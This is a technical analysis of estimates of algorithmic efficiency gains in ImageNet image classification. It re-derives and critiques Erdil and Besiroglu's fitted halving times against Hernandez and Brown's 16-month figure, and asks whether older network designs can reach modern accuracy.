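$$h = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} = 0.693 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 0.67 \text{ years}$$

This is about 8.1 months. The headline figure of 8.95 months is the mean over the bootstrap refits, which have a long tail of slow rates. At 8.95 months, the compute needed falls about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, or from a 10-fold to a 1.4-fold fall a year.

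Erdil and Besiroglu also state the rate as growth of about 101% a year in effective compute. This is a continuously compounded rate, because it is a ratio of coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so it means a 2.7-fold gain each year. Reading it as one doubling a year would wrongly give a halving time of 12 months.

### How much of the improvement came from algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same equation to divide the accuracy gains among algorithms, compute and data. The division depends on the order in which these inputs are changed, because adding compute raises accuracy by a different amount in an old network than in a new one. They therefore changed the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaged the results, a method known as Shapley values.

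Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a large Vision Transformer, algorithms' share falls to 44%. Across the pairs compared, it ranges from 25% to 71%.

The algorithms' share shrinks as the later model becomes more accurate, but this does not contradict their argument about targets, because the two calculations measure different things. The Shapley method is based on the compute and data that researchers actually added, and the designers of the most accurate models added a great deal of both. A fixed-target comparison estimates how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same accuracy, which can be far more than researchers have ever used.

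### Halving times at five targets

An appendix to the paper gives the estimated halving time at five top-1 targets. The yearly gains in the last column are calculated from these halving times.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

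The "factor of ten" comes from the first and last halving times, which differ by a factor of 11.5. Almost all of that difference arises in the final row, where the target nears the equation's data ceiling. As the target rises from 60% to 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third.

Hernandez and Brown only considered accuracy targets between AlexNet's accuracy and ResNet-50's, which is about 76% top-1. The estimated halving time in this table changes by less than a month across that range, so within it the estimates support their conclusion that the target makes little difference.

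Erdil and Besiroglu calculated these halving times rather than measuring them, almost certainly from their fitted equation. The appendix doesn't explain the calculation, but the fitted coefficients, applied to the decade from 2012 to 2022, reproduce the first four rows to within about 2%. If so, the table shares the equation's assumptions. It also gives no uncertainty intervals, although the interval around the headline rate spans a factor of seven.

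The final row is the least secure. According to the appendix, recent top models reached around 87% without extra training data, so 88% was beyond any of the ImageNet-only networks it covered. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), their summary for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu plot the compute needed to match well-known models over time and caution that the equation could be extrapolating "beyond its domain of validity". That caution applies at least as strongly to a halving time of twenty days.

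### Nine months against sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown reported. One is that AlexNet-level accuracy is a low target, which makes progress look slower. They describe AlexNet's performance as "36.7 top-1 accuracy", but 36.7% is its top-1 error rate. The mistake seems confined to that sentence, since the fitted equation puts AlexNet at about the right level.

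Their own table counts against this explanation. At a 60% target, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy, it gives a halving time of 7.72 months, less than half of 16 months. Raising the target to 80% shortens the halving time by only one month. If the low target caused the disagreement, the two studies should agree at AlexNet-level accuracy, but they don't.

The other reason is that software has improved. Libraries that run standard neural-network operations on graphics chips have become much faster, and so have the programming tools built on them. An old network retrained today benefits from these improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that re-implementation therefore hides part of the progress, which results from the original papers preserve.

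This is plausible for training time, but less so for training compute. A faster library completes the same operations sooner without reducing their number, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. The effect could enter Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset through the models whose compute they estimated from training time, because a shorter run would lower the estimate. They don't say how many models they estimated this way.

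The remaining explanation is that the two results differ by chance. The 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe the results as consistent in their summary for Epoch AI.

### Comments on the fitted rate

The headline rate of nine months is not tied to any one accuracy target. It comes from a fitted equation that "averages over different performance thresholds", as Anson Ho, who co-wrote a similar study of language models, writes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a blog post from June 2024. Ho reproduces the table of five halving times as evidence that the fixed-target method can give answers that differ tenfold. He notes that fitting an equation has drawbacks too. It needs a lot of data, which is scarce, so the estimates are noisy, and it assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

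The 8.95-month halving time is only loosely an average. The equation assumes that, apart from the data term, a year's progress is worth the same multiple of compute at every accuracy target, so the halving-time formula doesn't include accuracy. Every halving time in the table is shorter than 8.95 months, so the figure isn't an average of those either. The table's rates are faster partly because they include the small yearly improvement in using data, which the headline rate leaves out.

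Ho also raises a problem of definition that neither method settles. Progress between 2020 and 2024 could mean the catch-up gain, which is how much less compute the 2024 algorithms need to match the best accuracy of 2020. It could also mean the frontier gain, which is how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the best accuracy of 2024. Ho notes that people often confuse the two, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

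Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later essay by Ho that is mostly about language models, compares the two methods directly. Fixed-target estimates usually use only a few models, and at one capability level the method gave an improvement of 30,000-fold a year. Ho treats such results as outliers and uses the median across targets. The median across Erdil and Besiroglu's five targets is 6.71 months, and the 88% row has almost no influence on it.

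The fitted method also has a weakness, which Epoch AI's essay credits Parker Whitfill with identifying. Ho's study of language models assumed that all models from the same year had equally good algorithms. If the laboratories that spend most on compute also have the best algorithms, the fit overstates the effect of compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too slow. If laboratories with less compute have the better algorithms, the estimate is too fast. Whitfill's analysis suggested that the true rate for language models might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper had estimated. The image-classification equation makes the same assumption, so its nine-month estimate could be wrong in either direction, but the ninefold figure does not apply to it.

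Despite these doubts, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, uses the fitted rate from Erdil and Besiroglu as its baseline for algorithmic progress. That rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a 2.5-fold yearly gain, which is equivalent to a halving time of nine months.

Experiments on language models have since tested the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same multiple of compute at every scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from MIT FutureTech, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language network. According to Epoch AI's essay, the Transformer's saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper also reports that the measured rate depends strongly on the reference algorithm, and that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against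 another. If image classifiers behave the same way, Erdil and Besiroglu were right that a low target can hide progress, but their equation can't capture the effect because it assumes the same yearly saving for small and large networks.

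## Where the tenfold spread comes from

The derivation below solves Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation for a general accuracy target to show which coefficient makes the halving time change with the target. It uses their published coefficients, but neither the derivation nor the resulting figures appear in their paper.

### The halving time at any target

For a network trained only on the standard 1.28 million ImageNet images, the term for extra data is zero. The data ceiling, *s*, then depends only on the year:

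$$s = \sigma\big(\beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}} (\text{year} - 2012)\big)$$

Accuracy is σ(*C*) times *s*, so a network reaches the target *a* when σ(*C*) equals *a/s*. The inverse of the logistic function turns a fraction *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Applying it to both sides and solving for compute, in multiples of AlexNet's, gives

$$\ln(\text{compute}) = \frac{1}{\alpha_{\text{compute}}} \left[ \ln \frac{a/s}{1 - a/s} - \alpha_1 - \alpha_{\text{year}} (\text{year} - 2012) \right]$$

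Two things inside the bracket change as the years pass. The last term grows by α_year each year, which is the ordinary gain in using compute. The ceiling also rises slightly, so *a/s* falls and its log-odds fall with it. A logistic curve rises at the rate β_year × *s*(1 − *s*), and carrying this through the log-odds gives a yearly fall of β_year × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *a/s*). Compute halves when its logarithm has fallen by ln 2, so the halving time in years is

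$$h(a) = \frac{\ln 2 \times \alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}} + \beta_{\text{year}} \dfrac{1 - s}{1 - a/s}}$$

The target *a* appears only in the fraction at the bottom right. The numerator, 1 − *s*, is the accuracy that the network loses because its data is limited. The denominator, 1 − *a/s*, is the further loss from limited compute that the target allows. When the target is easy, this allowance is large, and a small rise in the ceiling *s* hardly changes it. When the target is close to the ceiling, the allowance is so small that the same rise can multiply it and save a great deal of compute.

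With the published coefficients and a ceiling of 86.5%, which the equation reaches in about 2016, the formula gives these halving times:

| Target (top-1) | Allowance for limited compute, 1 − *a/s* | Fraction multiplying β_year | Halving time from the formula (months) | Published halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.6% | 0.44 | 7.7 | 7.72 |
| 70% | 19.1% | 0.71 | 7.4 | 7.46 |
| 80% | 7.5% | 1.8 | 6.6 | 6.71 |
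| 84% | 2.9% | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.35 |

With the ceiling for 2017, the middle of the decade, the formula gives values within 1% of the published ones in all four rows. Only the year can be adjusted, so this is strong evidence that the table comes from the fitted equation. The check uses the printed, rounded coefficients, and a comparison with the code Erdil and Besiroglu published in an online notebook would be a firmer test.

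The year used for the ceiling affects the halving time more at hard targets than at easy ones. At 60%, the formula gives a halving time of 7.6 months with the 2012 ceiling and 7.7 months with the 2022 one. At 84%, it gives 4.2 months and 6.0 months, because the target is closer to the 2012 ceiling. Under the equation, the rate of improvement at a hard target slows over time, so a single halving time for that target is an average.

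### The coefficient behind the spread

If β_year were zero, old and new methods would have the same ceiling, like the two networks in the invented example when their plateaus were equal. The second term in the denominator would be zero, and every target below the ceiling would have the same halving time, 8.1 months. All of the variation between targets therefore depends on the claim that newer methods have a higher ceiling on the same images.

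The evidence for that claim is weak, because the standard error of β_year, 0.034, is larger than the estimate itself. Erdil and Besiroglu also express the effect as growth in effective data of about 38% a year, with an interval from a 47% fall to a 134% rise. Putting the two ends of the coefficient's interval into the formula, with everything else unchanged and the ceiling held at 86.5%, gives very different tables:

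| β_year | 60% target | 70% target | 80% target | 84% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.036 | 8.9 months | 9.6 months | 13.6 months | compute needed rises |
| 0 | 8.1 months | 8.1 months | 8.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.019 (the estimate) | 7.7 months | 7.4 months | 6.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 0.089 | 6.5 months | 5.8 months | 4.0 months | 2.2 months |

The outer rows are not true intervals, because a refit that changed β_year would also change the other coefficients. They do show that the data don't settle even the direction of the effect. A negative β_year would mean that newer methods have a lower ceiling than older ones, so harder targets would show slower progress. That is hard to believe historically, but the best accuracy could still rise if researchers kept adding compute.

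The coefficient is hard to estimate because more than half of the 124 models learned from the same 1.28 million images. For these models, the fit has to separate methods that save compute from methods that raise the accuracy ceiling, and both improve over time. The two have almost the same effect on a network far below the ceiling, so only networks close to it, or networks trained on more images, help to distinguish them.

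Even if the estimate is exactly right, it describes a small part of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu split the contribution of algorithms into better use of compute and better use of data. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, better use of compute accounts for 59.7% of the accuracy gain and better use of data for 5.2%. Across all the pairs of models they compare, the data share stays between 4.4% and 6.4%. The whole spread in halving times therefore comes from better use of data, which explains about a twentieth of the improvement.

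### Why the 88% target is unusable

In 2012 the ceiling is σ(1.783), or 85.6%. Ten years of β_year add 0.19 to 1.783, which raises the ceiling to σ(1.973), or 87.8%, in 2022. So the equation predicts that no amount of compute reaches 88% on ImageNet images alone with the methods of any year from 2012 to 2022. The efficiency factor at this target is undefined for the same reason as at 82% in the invented example.

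The published halving time of 0.67 months must come from a year or a set of coefficients that puts the ceiling a little higher. With the printed coefficients, the ceiling passes 88% at about the start of 2023, but a halving time of 0.67 months requires a ceiling of about 88.1%, which comes later that year. The rate without the data term is also 0.67, but in years. Nothing in the paper connects the two figures, and the matching digits may be a coincidence.

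The tenfold figure is very sensitive to the estimated accuracy ceiling. For an 88% target, the halving time is 0.3 months with a ceiling of 88.05%, 2.3 months with a ceiling of 88.5%, and 3.7 months with a ceiling of 89%. The halving time at a 60% target is 7.7 months, so the spread would be 25-fold with the lowest of these ceilings and about twofold with the highest. These ceilings differ by less than a percentage point, but the fit leaves the ceiling uncertain by several points. The coefficient β₁, which sets the ceiling's starting level, has a standard error of 0.285, and an increase of only 0.12 would raise the 2022 ceiling from 87.8% to 89%.

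The scatter of real networks around the equation is also large compared with the movement of its ceiling. The coefficient table lists the size of the random noise, δ, as −2.160, which makes sense only as a logarithm, since a spread can't be negative. It corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.115 in log-odds, or 1.3 percentage points for a network at 87% accuracy. The ceiling moves 2.2 points in a decade, which is less than two typical misses. Because a real network can also land above its predicted accuracy, 87% on ImageNet alone, where the equation's ceiling for 2021 is 87.6%, does not contradict the fit.

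Training on more images would raise the accuracy ceiling. Under the equation, the methods of 2012 could approach 88% with about 28 times as many images, or roughly 36 million, and the methods of 2022 would have a ceiling of 89.3% with ten times as many. But the comparison would then no longer use a fixed training set, and part of any saving in compute would come from the extra images.

### An 80% target worked through

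The rows from 60% to 84% are more reliable than the last one, but they also involve large extrapolations. The 2012 ceiling is 85.6%, so a network at 80% must have σ(*C*) = 0.80/0.856 = 0.935. The log-odds of 0.935 are 2.66, and subtracting α₁ (0.889) and dividing by α_compute (0.154) gives 11.5. This is the natural logarithm of the required compute relative to AlexNet's, so the methods of 2012 would need about 97,000 times AlexNet's compute to reach 80%.

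By 2020 the ceiling is 87.4%, so reaching 80% requires log-odds of 2.38. Eight years of α_year contribute 1.272 and α₁ contributes 0.889 as before, which leaves 0.22. Dividing that by 0.154 gives the logarithm of about 4.2. With 2020 methods, 80% takes about four times AlexNet's compute, slightly less than the five times that ResNet-50 used in 2015 to reach about 76%.

The same steps at other targets give the table below, in multiples of AlexNet's compute.

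| Target (top-1) | 2012 methods | 2020 methods | Reduction over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.00013 | 6,000-fold |
| 70% | 53 | 0.007 | 7,800-fold |
| 80% | 97,000 | 4.2 | 23,000-fold |
| 84% | 450 million | 930 | 480,000-fold |
| 88% | unreachable | unreachable | undefined |

More efficient use of compute accounts for a 3,900-fold reduction in every row that shows a reduction. The rising accuracy ceiling multiplies that by about 6 at the 80% target and about 125 at 84%. Halving time depends on the logarithm of the total reduction, so an 80-fold difference between the 60% and 84% rows appears in the published table as halving times of 7.72 and 5.35 months.

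No one trained a network to check the figures in the middle column. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs of any kind grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. A run with 100,000 times AlexNet's compute would therefore be roughly on the scale of the largest runs in 2018, and one with 450 million times would be 1,500 times larger than those. The equation's 2012 figures describe a network built with 2012 ideas but trained with the compute of later years, which the designers in the sample had no reason to try. The sample also has few early models, so little evidence constrains the ceiling that the figures depend on.

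That ceiling affects the estimate even for an 80% target. At the lower end of the interval for β₁, the ceiling for 2012 methods is 76.7%, so they can never reach 80%. At the upper end it is 91.0%, and with the other coefficients unchanged they need about 1,200 times AlexNet's compute instead of 97,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's caution about extrapolation, in their summary for Epoch AI, applies to these figures too. Another appendix of the paper plots predictions across combinations of year, compute and data, with a warning that uncertainty is high for some of them. Only experiments can show whether real older designs can reach such accuracies when scaled up.

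### The same low target in both papers

Comparing the two papers at an easy target avoids most of the problem with ceilings. The published halving time at 60% is evidence against the idea that Hernandez and Brown's rate was slow because their target was low. The formula doesn't give a 16-month halving time at any lower target either.

As *a* falls towards zero, the fraction in the formula shrinks to 1 − *s*, and the halving time rises only to 7.9 months. At 60% accuracy, the equation's compute requirement falls from 0.78 times AlexNet's in 2012 to about 1/2,600 of AlexNet's in 2019. This is a 2,000-fold reduction, compared with 44-fold for the retrained networks over the same seven years.

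If the halving time is half as long, compute halves twice as many times over the same period. This squares the total reduction, and 44 squared is 1,936. A twofold disagreement about the rate therefore becomes a 46-fold disagreement about the compute needed in 2019.

The two targets differ, but the difference can't explain the gap. Erdil and Besiroglu's 63% top-1 figure is the accuracy of the original AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown's target comes from the less accurate open-source version, so its top-1 equivalent must be lower, perhaps somewhat below 60%. Lowering the target in the formula by one percentage point lengthens the halving time by only a few hundredths of a month.

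The equation's figure for 2019, a 2,600-fold reduction in compute, is hard to reconcile with how networks train. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet-level accuracy in four epochs, using one 44th of AlexNet's compute. To do so with one 2,600th, it would have to train for only about 7% of an epoch, seeing some 88,000 photographs once each, or 88 per category. ShuffleNet v2 uses far fewer operations per image, but it would still have to reach that accuracy in about a fifth of an epoch, and it actually needed 20 epochs.

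A less extreme test uses fully trained networks. Hernandez and Brown trained four small networks for 90 epochs, the same number as AlexNet, and list their final top-1 accuracy. Because the number of epochs is the same, each network's compute relative to AlexNet's is its number of operations per image divided by AlexNet's 0.77 billion. The equation then predicts each network's accuracy from this ratio and the year of publication.

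| Network | Year | Compute relative to AlexNet | Accuracy from the equation | Hernandez and Brown's run | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 0.74 | 72.6% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 2018 | 0.43 | 73.7% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| ShuffleNet v2 (1.5x) | 2018 | 0.40 | 73.6% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 0.18 | 69.9% | 64.6% | 67.6% |

The equation's predictions are too high in all four cases, by 1.6 to 5.3 points compared with the retrained networks and by 1.7 to 2.3 points compared with the original papers, whose training runs may have been longer. For ResNet-50, which used about five times AlexNet's compute, the same method predicts roughly 72%, but the network reached about 76%. Five networks are too few to establish a pattern, and coding the year differently would move each prediction by up to about a point. But errors like these would make the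 equation overstate how well recent methods work on small budgets, and so exaggerate progress at easy targets.

Part of the spread comes from what each study sampled. Erdil and Besiroglu sampled each paper's best models. Designers in 2019 were aiming for high accuracy, so that sample probably contains few recent networks trained with a tiny fraction of AlexNet's compute. The 60% row of the halving-time table extrapolates downwards for recent methods, just as the 80% row extrapolates upwards for old ones. Hernandez and Brown counted compute only until a network passed the target.

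A network stopped partway through training is usually less accurate than it would be after a run planned for the same amount of compute, because its learning rate is still high. For EfficientNet-b0's four epochs, the equation predicts about 70% top-1 accuracy, at least seven points above the network's accuracy at that stage. Planning a four-epoch run and lowering the learning rate in time might close some of that difference. Hernandez and Brown expected such tuning to raise their 44-fold figure. It would bring the two papers' results closer, but it would have to cut the compute another 46-fold to make them agree.

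The rest of the gap may be estimation error, since 16 months lies inside the published interval. Over 84 months, the slow end of that interval corresponds to a 10-fold reduction and the fast end to a reduction of about 13 million-fold. Designers also tended to use more compute over time, so the fit can easily attribute gains from compute to the passage of time, or the reverse. If α_compute were 0.20 instead of 0.154 and α_year were 0.104 instead of 0.159, the halving time would be 16 months without the data term. Both values lie inside their published intervals, though the pair might fit the models less well.

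## Whether older models can reach higher accuracy at any cost

According to Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, reaching 80% top-1 accuracy with 2012 methods would take about 97,000 times AlexNet's compute. This estimate assumes that an old design could reach 80% with enough compute. If it couldn't, the efficiency factor at 80% is undefined. Either way, measuring efficiency at an accuracy the old network has already reached would miss much of the improvement.

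### Catch-up gains and frontier gains

Anson Ho's distinction between catch-up and frontier gains, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, comes down to two ratios of compute. If *a*₁ is the best accuracy of the old methods and *a*₂ the best accuracy of the new ones, then

$$\text{catch-up gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(a_1)}{C_{\text{new}}(a_1)}, \qquad \text{frontier gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(a_2)}{C_{\text{new}}(a_2)}$$

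The catch-up gain and the frontier gain are both values of the efficiency factor *R(a)*, each at a particular accuracy target, so choosing between them means choosing an accuracy. The 44-fold figure is a catch-up gain because its target is AlexNet's accuracy, and both of its compute figures come from actual training runs. The numerator of a frontier gain is the compute needed to train an older model to a newer model's accuracy, and that run usually hasn't been done.

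On a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of compute, the horizontal distance between the two curves is the logarithm of the efficiency factor. The two gains are equal if that distance is the same at both accuracies. Epoch AI's essay on software progress illustrates this case with parallel lines. If the new curve is steeper, the distance grows with accuracy and the frontier gain is larger. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM follows this pattern. Extending both lines to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that estimate is almost entirely extrapolation.

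Hernandez and Brown argue that catch-up gains miss the larger part of progress. Their own measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the gain from AlexNet reaching an accuracy that no earlier system had. They did not estimate that gain. They instead imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They think this could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and they suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more.

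They also argue that, far enough back in time, the only method is brute-force search, which takes far too much computation for most problems. The total gain before a capability first appears is then astronomically larger than any gain afterwards, and they infer that efficiency on a task may often improve faster before that point than after it. The total is large, but it accumulates over an unlimited period, so it gives no rate for any particular seven years, and the 1,000-fold figure for DQN is a guess.

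Hernandez and Brown suggest using scaling laws to estimate a frontier gain without training the old method to the new accuracy. Scaling laws are curves fitted to performance at smaller amounts of compute, and for language models they had held over several orders of magnitude. A researcher fits a curve to the old method's results, extends it to the new accuracy and reads off the compute required. The estimate is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

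John Wentworth's 2023 post, *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, cited the 44-fold result and the later nine-month estimate to argue that better algorithms now contributed more than bigger training runs. In the comments, a reader proposed the reverse test, which would measure how long past record-holding networks must train to match the best current one. The reader wasn't sure that it would work, and asked whether any amount of training short of astronomical would make AlexNet as capable as a modern classifier. The reader compared Hernandez and Brown's result to finding the age at which a person with an IQ of 150 can do what an adult with an IQ of 70 can do, and was more curious how long the person with an IQ of 70 would need to catch up.

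Frontier gains would be smaller than catch-up gains if new methods helped little at the frontier. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* added a time trend to its regression of ImageNet error on compute and found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, a doubling time of about 11 months. But it notes that this improvement may apply mainly away from the cutting edge, as in Hernandez and Brown's measurement, and less to raising the best accuracy. Better algorithms may also depend on more compute themselves, according to the paper.

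### What counts as an older model

The reverse test doesn't specify what the experimenter may change about the old network. There are at least three versions, and they have different answers:

- A fixed network keeps its structure, size and training recipe, and only the length of training changes.
- A scaled-up architecture keeps its design and recipe, but the experimenter adds layers, units or larger images.
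- An old architecture with a modern recipe keeps its design, at the original size or a larger one, but learns with later training methods.

Hernandez and Brown's idea of scaling up is close to the version with a larger architecture. It allows more compute, more parameters, some tuning and extra data to prevent overfitting (learning quirks of the training images that don't apply to new ones), "but nothing more clever than that". Because it allows extra data, it can't be used for comparisons on the fixed ImageNet training set.

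The researchers first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but no one can observe that. The closest experiment they could think of was giving the problem to talented physicists and mathematicians who didn't know modern machine learning, without showing them later results. They judged this too expensive. It would also have made the question less clear, since a team with 1,000 times more compute would have run more experiments and probably found some of the later ideas.

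### A fixed network

Hernandez and Brown's appendix gives final accuracies for five of the networks they retrained. The last column below is calculated from their operation counts, with 90 epochs for every network.

| Network | Final top-5 accuracy, their run | Final top-5 accuracy, PyTorch's version | Compute to reach AlexNet-level (petaFLOP) | Compute for the full run (petaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
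| AlexNet | 79.0% | 79.1% | 266 | 266 |
| SqueezeNet v1.1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 73 | 124 |
| VGG-11 | 86.8% | 88.6% | 368 | 2,758 |
| GoogLeNet | 88.0% | 89.5% | 61 | 691 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 119 | 1,334 |

VGG-11 needs about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet-level accuracy, but only VGG-11 reaches 80%, so raising the target by one percentage point reverses their ranking.

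VGG-11 did not hold the record in either ranking because of GoogLeNet, from the same year. In the same table, GoogLeNet reached AlexNet-level accuracy with a sixth of VGG-11's compute, and its final accuracy was 1.2 points higher than VGG-11's with a quarter of the compute.

A network's plateau also depends on who trains and scores it. The original papers reported higher accuracy than the retrained networks reached, with 93.0% for VGG (not from a single crop of each image) and 83.0% for AlexNet. AlexNet therefore meets an 81% target by its original figure but not by its retrained one.

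Longer training does not always get a model past the plateau. AlexNet gained only 0.3 points in its last 28 epochs, and extra epochs can reduce the accuracy of larger networks. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained a 200-layer ResNet for 350 epochs instead of 90, using nearly four times the compute. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network had begun to overfit.

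A fixed network with its original recipe therefore fails the reverse test. This result is weak, though, because hardly anyone with 100 times the compute would use it to train the same small network for longer on the same images.

### The same design made larger

AlexNet and VGG are plain networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next. Adding layers is the natural way to enlarge a plain network, but it can make the network less accurate. In the 2015 paper that introduced ResNet, He and colleagues found that a plain network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, and they used residual connections to fix the problem.

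More recent experiments confirm that plain networks are hard to improve by adding operations. In *RepVGG*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained several networks for 120 epochs with the same simple settings. VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-11, reached 72.2% top-1 accuracy with 15.5 billion operations per image, while ResNet-34 reached 74.2% with 3.7 billion. VGG-16 used about four times as many operations and finished two points lower, even though a VGG-16 that gets above 72% can include modern components such as batch normalization.

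They also tested a 28-layer network of their own with and without its extra branches. Without them it reached 72.4% accuracy. Adding a residual-style shortcut around each layer raised this to 74.8%, adding only small side branches raised it to 73.2%, and adding both raised it to 75.1%. Most of the benefit came from the shortcuts, which the 2012 and 2014 designs lacked.

The best plain networks that Ding and colleagues cite from other researchers reach about the same accuracy. A VGG network reached 74.5% with a special pruning method. Another network, with 147 million weights, reached 74.6%, two points below a ResNet-101 with 45 million. These attempts all reached between 72% and 75%, but they don't establish a limit, because none of them used thousands of times AlexNet's compute.

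AlexNet has been enlarged at least once. *Building effective deep neural network architectures one feature at a time* (2017) describes two ImageNet runs that expanded an all-convolutional version of AlexNet, which lacks the original's large final layers. In the better run, top-5 accuracy rose from 79.9% to 84.1% and top-1 from 56.3% to 62.2%. Training time rose from 28 hours to 134, a factor of 4.8. The number of weights fell slightly, from 35.2 to 34.8 million, so the improvement came from arranging the layers differently rather than from adding weights. The paper calls this a very brief proof of concept.

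This shows that AlexNet's general design can exceed 79%, but it uses compute inefficiently. GoogLeNet's full training run reaches 88.0% with 2.6 times AlexNet's compute. The experiment doesn't show whether another fivefold increase in compute would add four more points or none, and ResNet-50's 92.9% is still almost nine points higher.

Residual networks grow more gracefully. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, list the accuracy of PyTorch's standard versions and count the operations for each size:

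| Network | Billion operations per image | Top-1 accuracy with the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.9 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.6 | 78.3% |

These numbers allow a rough version of the scaling-law method that Hernandez and Brown proposed. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, error falls from 23.9% to 21.7% while operations grow 2.8-fold, so error scales roughly as operations to the power −0.093. Extrapolating this trend, a model would need three times ResNet-152's operations to reach 80.4% accuracy. Training that model for 90 epochs would take about 45 times AlexNet's compute.

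Using the published coefficients of Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the methods of 2015 would need about 3,300 times AlexNet's compute to reach the same 80.4%. That is about 70 times the straight-line estimate, and both figures are extrapolations to an accuracy that 2015 methods hadn't reached. The equation's estimate is probably too high, since the equation also predicted only 72% for a ResNet-50 that reached 76%. The straight-line estimate is probably too low.

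If operations grow in proportion to depth and image area, the line predicts about 79.4% for a 200-layer ResNet on images 256 pixels wide. Bello and colleagues trained this model for 90 epochs with a stepped learning rate and reached 79.0%. The shortfall is small and could come from differences between the two groups' code, but it supports the suspicion of diminishing returns.

To test whether error stops following a power law as networks grow, Bello and colleagues trained ResNets of 26 to 400 layers at several widths and image sizes. They trained each for 350 epochs, with stronger protection against overfitting for the larger ones. Error followed a power law for the smaller networks but not for the larger ones. Networks with the same number of operations also differed widely in accuracy, depending on their depth, width and image size. Bello and colleagues attribute the difference from language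 models to the fixed training set. The data ceiling in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation has a similar effect.

The compute an enlarged old design needs depends on how the experimenter enlarges it. In 10-epoch runs, Bello and colleagues got the best results by widening the network. In 350-epoch runs, deepening it worked much better, and widening sometimes lowered accuracy. Hernandez and Brown cite a result from *EfficientNet* that balanced enlargement can cut compute at least fivefold compared with cruder methods, and their own shrunken ResNet-50 cut compute 2.1-fold at AlexNet-level accuracy. Part of any measured frontier gain could come simply from better knowledge of how to choose a network's size.

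### Old designs with modern recipes

Wightman and colleagues describe a published accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and measurement noise. New architectures usually come with new recipes, and their designers compare them with old results from weaker recipes. To separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, Wightman and colleagues kept ResNet-50's architecture fixed and searched for the best recipe they could find.

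The recipes train the network on randomly distorted images and blends of training images. They treat a blend of two photographs as containing both objects, so either label counts as correct. They also use a different method for adjusting the weights when training with large batches, and a smoothly declining learning rate. The compute column below is calculated from the number of epochs and the image size, since an image 160 pixels wide takes about half the operations of one 224 pixels wide.

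| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Training image width | Compute relative to the standard recipe | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch standard | 90 | 224 | 1 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The three new runs took 15, 55 and 110 hours on four V100 GPUs. Random variation between runs is small compared with the gains. Across 100 repetitions of A2 with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

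A3 is two points more accurate than the standard recipe and uses little more than half the compute. For a target of 76.1%, the recipe alone therefore gives a catch-up gain of at least 1.8-fold, and more if A3's training could be shortened. The standard recipe cannot reach 80.4% with this network, so the frontier gain is undefined at that target. If the old recipe may use a bigger ResNet, the straight-line estimate is that it would need 45 times AlexNet's compute. A1 needs 35 times, so the gain is only 1.3-fold. The equation's estimate for the old recipe is 3,300 times AlexNet's compute, which makes the gain more than 90-fold.

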